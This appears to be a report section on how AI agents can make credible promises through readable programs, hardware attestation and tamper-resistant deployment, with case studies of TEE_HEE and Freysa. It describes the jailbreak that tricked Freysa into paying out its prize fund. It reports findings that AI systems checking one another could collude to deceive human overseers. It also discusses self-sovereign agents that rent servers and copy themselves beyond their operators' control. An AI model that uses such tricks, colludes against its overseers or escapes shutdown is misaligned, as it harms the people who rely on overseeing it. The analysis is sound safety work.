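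Real tasks aren't fully independent, because the same model handles all of them and similar inputs can trigger the same fault. Suppose the 10,000 deliveries come in 100 batches, and every message in a batch uses the same wording. If each batch has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering the fault, the chance of any departure falls to about 1 per cent, but all 100 deliveries in an affected batch would go wrong. The average number of departures is still one, the same as when the deliveries are independent. That average no longer applies if a courier deliberately searches for a bad input, because an input that works once can be reused on every later delivery.

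The payment program would still block every excessive charge the model attempted, so these rates matter most for instructions that no simple program can check, such as treating customers fairly.

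## Using a fixed AI agent to make a credible promise

An agent that occasionally departs from its objective may still be reliable enough for others to deal with, provided they know how often it fails and know that its owner can't secretly replace it. The owner can also gain by giving up the power to replace it.

### Why giving up a choice can pay

Suppose the delivery firm and a rival agree to carry each other's surplus parcels on the busiest day of the year. That morning, without knowing the other's choice, each firm decides whether to load the other's parcels (cooperate) or leave them behind (defect). The table gives the delivery firm's payoffs, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

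| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Firm defects | 5 | 1 |

The firm earns more by defecting whatever the rival does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The rival is in the same position, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each by cooperating. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because the rival can see that the firm would still gain by breaking its word.

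The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that this works only if the other side believes in the limit. Here the limit also has to be conditional. If the firm made itself unable to defect at all, the rival would defect and earn 5. The firm needs to commit to cooperating if the rival does and defecting otherwise. The rival then earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

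*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of cooperation that can fail without a credible promise. A driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car won't stay in the driver's lane. Countries could all gain from agreeing to share supplies in a pandemic, but each would face great pressure to break the agreement once the crisis came. The political scientist James Fearon used the same problem to explain some wars. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to respect today's settlement later, so its neighbour may attack before losing its advantage.

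### Promises that another program can read

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both firms submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If one firm switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the firm that switched earns at most 1, so both firms submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. Both firms submitting programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

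CliqueBot is fragile. The 2016 paper *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* notes that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. It describes a sturdier program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because no valid proof can show that a defector will cooperate.

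What two copies of this program will do is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the result that two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs.

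Neither method suits an agent built on a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that another agent can't interpret a network's weights. They suggest having language models write their strategies as source code, which other language models can read. This would work for a simple rule about loading parcels, but not for an agent that is valuable because it makes judgements nobody can write as code.

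A third kind of program simulates the other program instead of reading it. It cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise copies what the simulated program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method can be used against programs that are hard to interpret. A rival that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while two copies of the program always cooperate and earn 3 each. Each copy may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. With three players the method fails, because each run starts an average of 1.9 new ones and the number of runs can grow without end.

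### What the hardware adds

All these programs work only if the code a player shows is the code that player runs. If the delivery firm could show the rival CliqueBot but run a program that always defects, it would earn 5. The rival would foresee this and ignore whatever the firm showed it. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, only the outcomes of the ordinary game remain, which here means that both firms defect.

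Attestation can supply the missing evidence that the program the rival has read is the one running. It fails if the firm has extracted the signing key from its own machine, since the firm can then forge the report. The program's decision must also take effect. If the program outputs "cooperate" but the firm's drivers leave the parcels in the depot, the rival still earns 0.

Hardware may also support a promise to forget something, which people can't credibly make. Suppose the delivery firm wants to sell a study of the city's traffic. A buyer wants to read the study before paying, but would then have little reason to pay. Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer send an agent running in a trusted execution environment. The agent could read the study, report whether it is worth the price, and delete it if there is no sale. Their analysis is theoretical, and they acknowledge that side-channel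 attacks might leak what the agent read.

Making promises easier to verify can hurt third parties. For example, the two firms could use the same attested agents to keep their prices high. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another's work could instead cooperate to deceive their human overseers. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation stood for collusion, programs that received more information about each other colluded more. Dafoe and colleagues add that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. A firm that can make credible promises this way can also make credible threats.

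### How reliable the agent has to be

An agent that uses a language model to judge whether the rival is cooperating will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it cooperates with a rival that cooperates, and *q* the probability that it cooperates with one that defects. A cooperating rival earns 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A defecting rival earns 5 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. The rival's expected payoffs are therefore:

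Cooperate: 3*p*

Defect: 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*

| Delivery firm's agent | *p* | *q* | Rival cooperates | Rival defects | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Seldom wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 1.2 | Cooperate |
| Too suspicious | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| Often wrong both ways | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Defect |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Defect |

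If the agent makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the rival should cooperate only if the agent is right more than five times in seven, or about 71 per cent of the time. The delivery firm benefits from a reliable agent too. If the rival cooperates with the agent that is seldom wrong, the firm gets 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1 on average, compared with 1 if both defect.

The rival can use a hash of the weights to identify the model it faces, but not to learn *p* or *q*. For that, it needs test results for that exact model with the same prompt and settings, which an attested test could provide. If the true rates are 0.95 and 0.05, a hundred tests of each kind are easily enough to show that cooperating is the better choice. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, the two choices are so close in value that the rival would need roughly 2,100 tests of each kind to be confident that defecting is better.

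Average rates can mislead, though, because a rival that intends to defect will look for ways to seem cooperative. Even if *p* is 0.95, defecting is better for the rival once it finds a message that raises *q* above about 0.46. An honest rival is also at risk, because tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction, as Duclaux and colleagues point out.

### TEE_HEE and its social media account

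In October 2024, members of Teleport, Flashbots and the AI group Nous Research released TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own wallet for the cryptocurrency ether. Earlier agents such as Truth Terminal had attracted large followings, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a person was writing the posts. Nous Research wanted to prove that only the agent could use TEE_HEE's account.

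The makers couldn't simply promise to forget the password, so they had a program inside an Intel TDX environment take over the account:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
2. The program logged in to the Twitter account and set another new password. It linked the account to that email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
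3. It requested an attestation report that included the name of the Twitter account.

The program also generated the wallet's private key, which never left the protected environment. The program's code was public, so anyone could check that it matched the measurement in the report and that it would request a report with that name only after changing the passwords. The report was therefore good evidence that the makers had locked themselves out.

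The evidence that nobody else influenced the posts was weaker, because the language model ran outside the protected environment and the makers trusted OpenRouter to run it faithfully.

The makers could also end the experiment by unplugging the one machine that ran it. After seven days, the program printed the account's credentials in a log so that a human administrator could recover the account. From then on, the original report no longer showed who was posting. X could also suspend the account at any time.

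### Freysa and the prize fund

Freysa was a game in which people paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a prize fund. It opened to the public on 22 November 2024. The agent's instructions forbade it from ever releasing the money and included the line "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost 10 dollars, each message raised the price by 0.78 per cent, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the fund.

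After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player won. The winner told the model that its tool for paying out the fund was meant for accepting money, then offered to donate $100. The model then called the tool, which released the prize. The Block reports a prize of $47,316.05, onchainlu's *Freysa* gives $47,148, and *0xfreysa/agent*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives about $45,000. The game used ether, so changes in ether's price may explain the differences.

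Players could inspect the prompt and the source code, so they had good evidence of the model's instructions. But the ban was only text for the model to interpret, and the software let the model pay out the whole fund. Onchainlu describes a later design, from early 2025, that keeps Freysa's keys in AWS Nitro Enclaves so that even its creators can't misuse them. That account doesn't establish whether the first game used them. If it did, the enclaves would have protected the keys from the creators but still signed the payment the model approved.

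The model failed once in 482 attempts, or about 0.2 per cent of the time. That rate would look excellent in an ordinary test, but here a single failure was enough to lose the whole prize. A firm that wanted to keep such a fund closed would give the model no tool for opening it.

Newer models seem harder to fool, but an outside rule still helps. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models each operated a cryptocurrency wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained planted deceptions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool. But both proposed a deposit to a fake service for moving money between blockchains, and a list of permitted recipients outside the model blocked it. The models had information showing that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

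*APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to make a payment agent send money to forbidden recipients. Nobody won the $5,000 top prize, despite 853 attacks at that level. A separate authorisation layer checked the payments during the contest, so the result provides little evidence of how well the model would have resisted alone.

### When nobody can alter the agent

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers and analysed ten recorded talks to learn why people who build such agents want them beyond human control. Trust was the main reason. If only the agent holds the keys to a fund, its founders can't sell the assets and disappear, and no company can secretly change how the agent works. One interviewee valued an agent's ability to keep carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it had left. Others hoped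 to avoid censorship and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Some of the trust seems misplaced. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", but Hu and colleagues cite research on deception, errors and biases in language models. They warn that locking an unreliable model in tamper-resistant hardware can make the harm worse, especially if there is no way to switch it off. For example, if nobody could alter an agent like Freysa, the same message would keep working on it until its fund was empty.

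After the AI agent Truth Terminal became associated with a cryptocurrency that peaked at a value of $1 billion, its creator saw that it needed supervision. He considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. As Hu and colleagues point out, creators of future agents don't have to do the same.

Operators can still control an agent that owns a wallet, because they can shut down the servers and models it depends on (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). That could change if an agent earned enough to rent its own servers and could copy itself to new ones. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and considers such agents a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* lists, among the defining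 features, the ability to move between hosting companies, which TEE_HEE lacked on its single machine.

An agent can make a credible promise with less independence than this. In the later Freysa design, the agent has sole control of its keys for a fixed period, after which a committee can approve changes to its code. Other people can rely on the agent until the period ends, and its makers can correct it afterwards, though the makers might need to stop a faulty agent sooner.

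An off switch can be used to break a promise. If the delivery firm turned off its agent after the rival had loaded the firm's parcels, the rival's parcels would stay in the depot and the firm would earn 5 instead of 3. To remove this temptation, the firm could leave a deposit worth more than 2 with the bank. The bank would pay the deposit to the rival unless the agent sent a signed report by noon that it had kept to the agreement. The firm could still switch off a faulty agent whenever it needed to, but if it did so to cheat, it would lose more than it gained.
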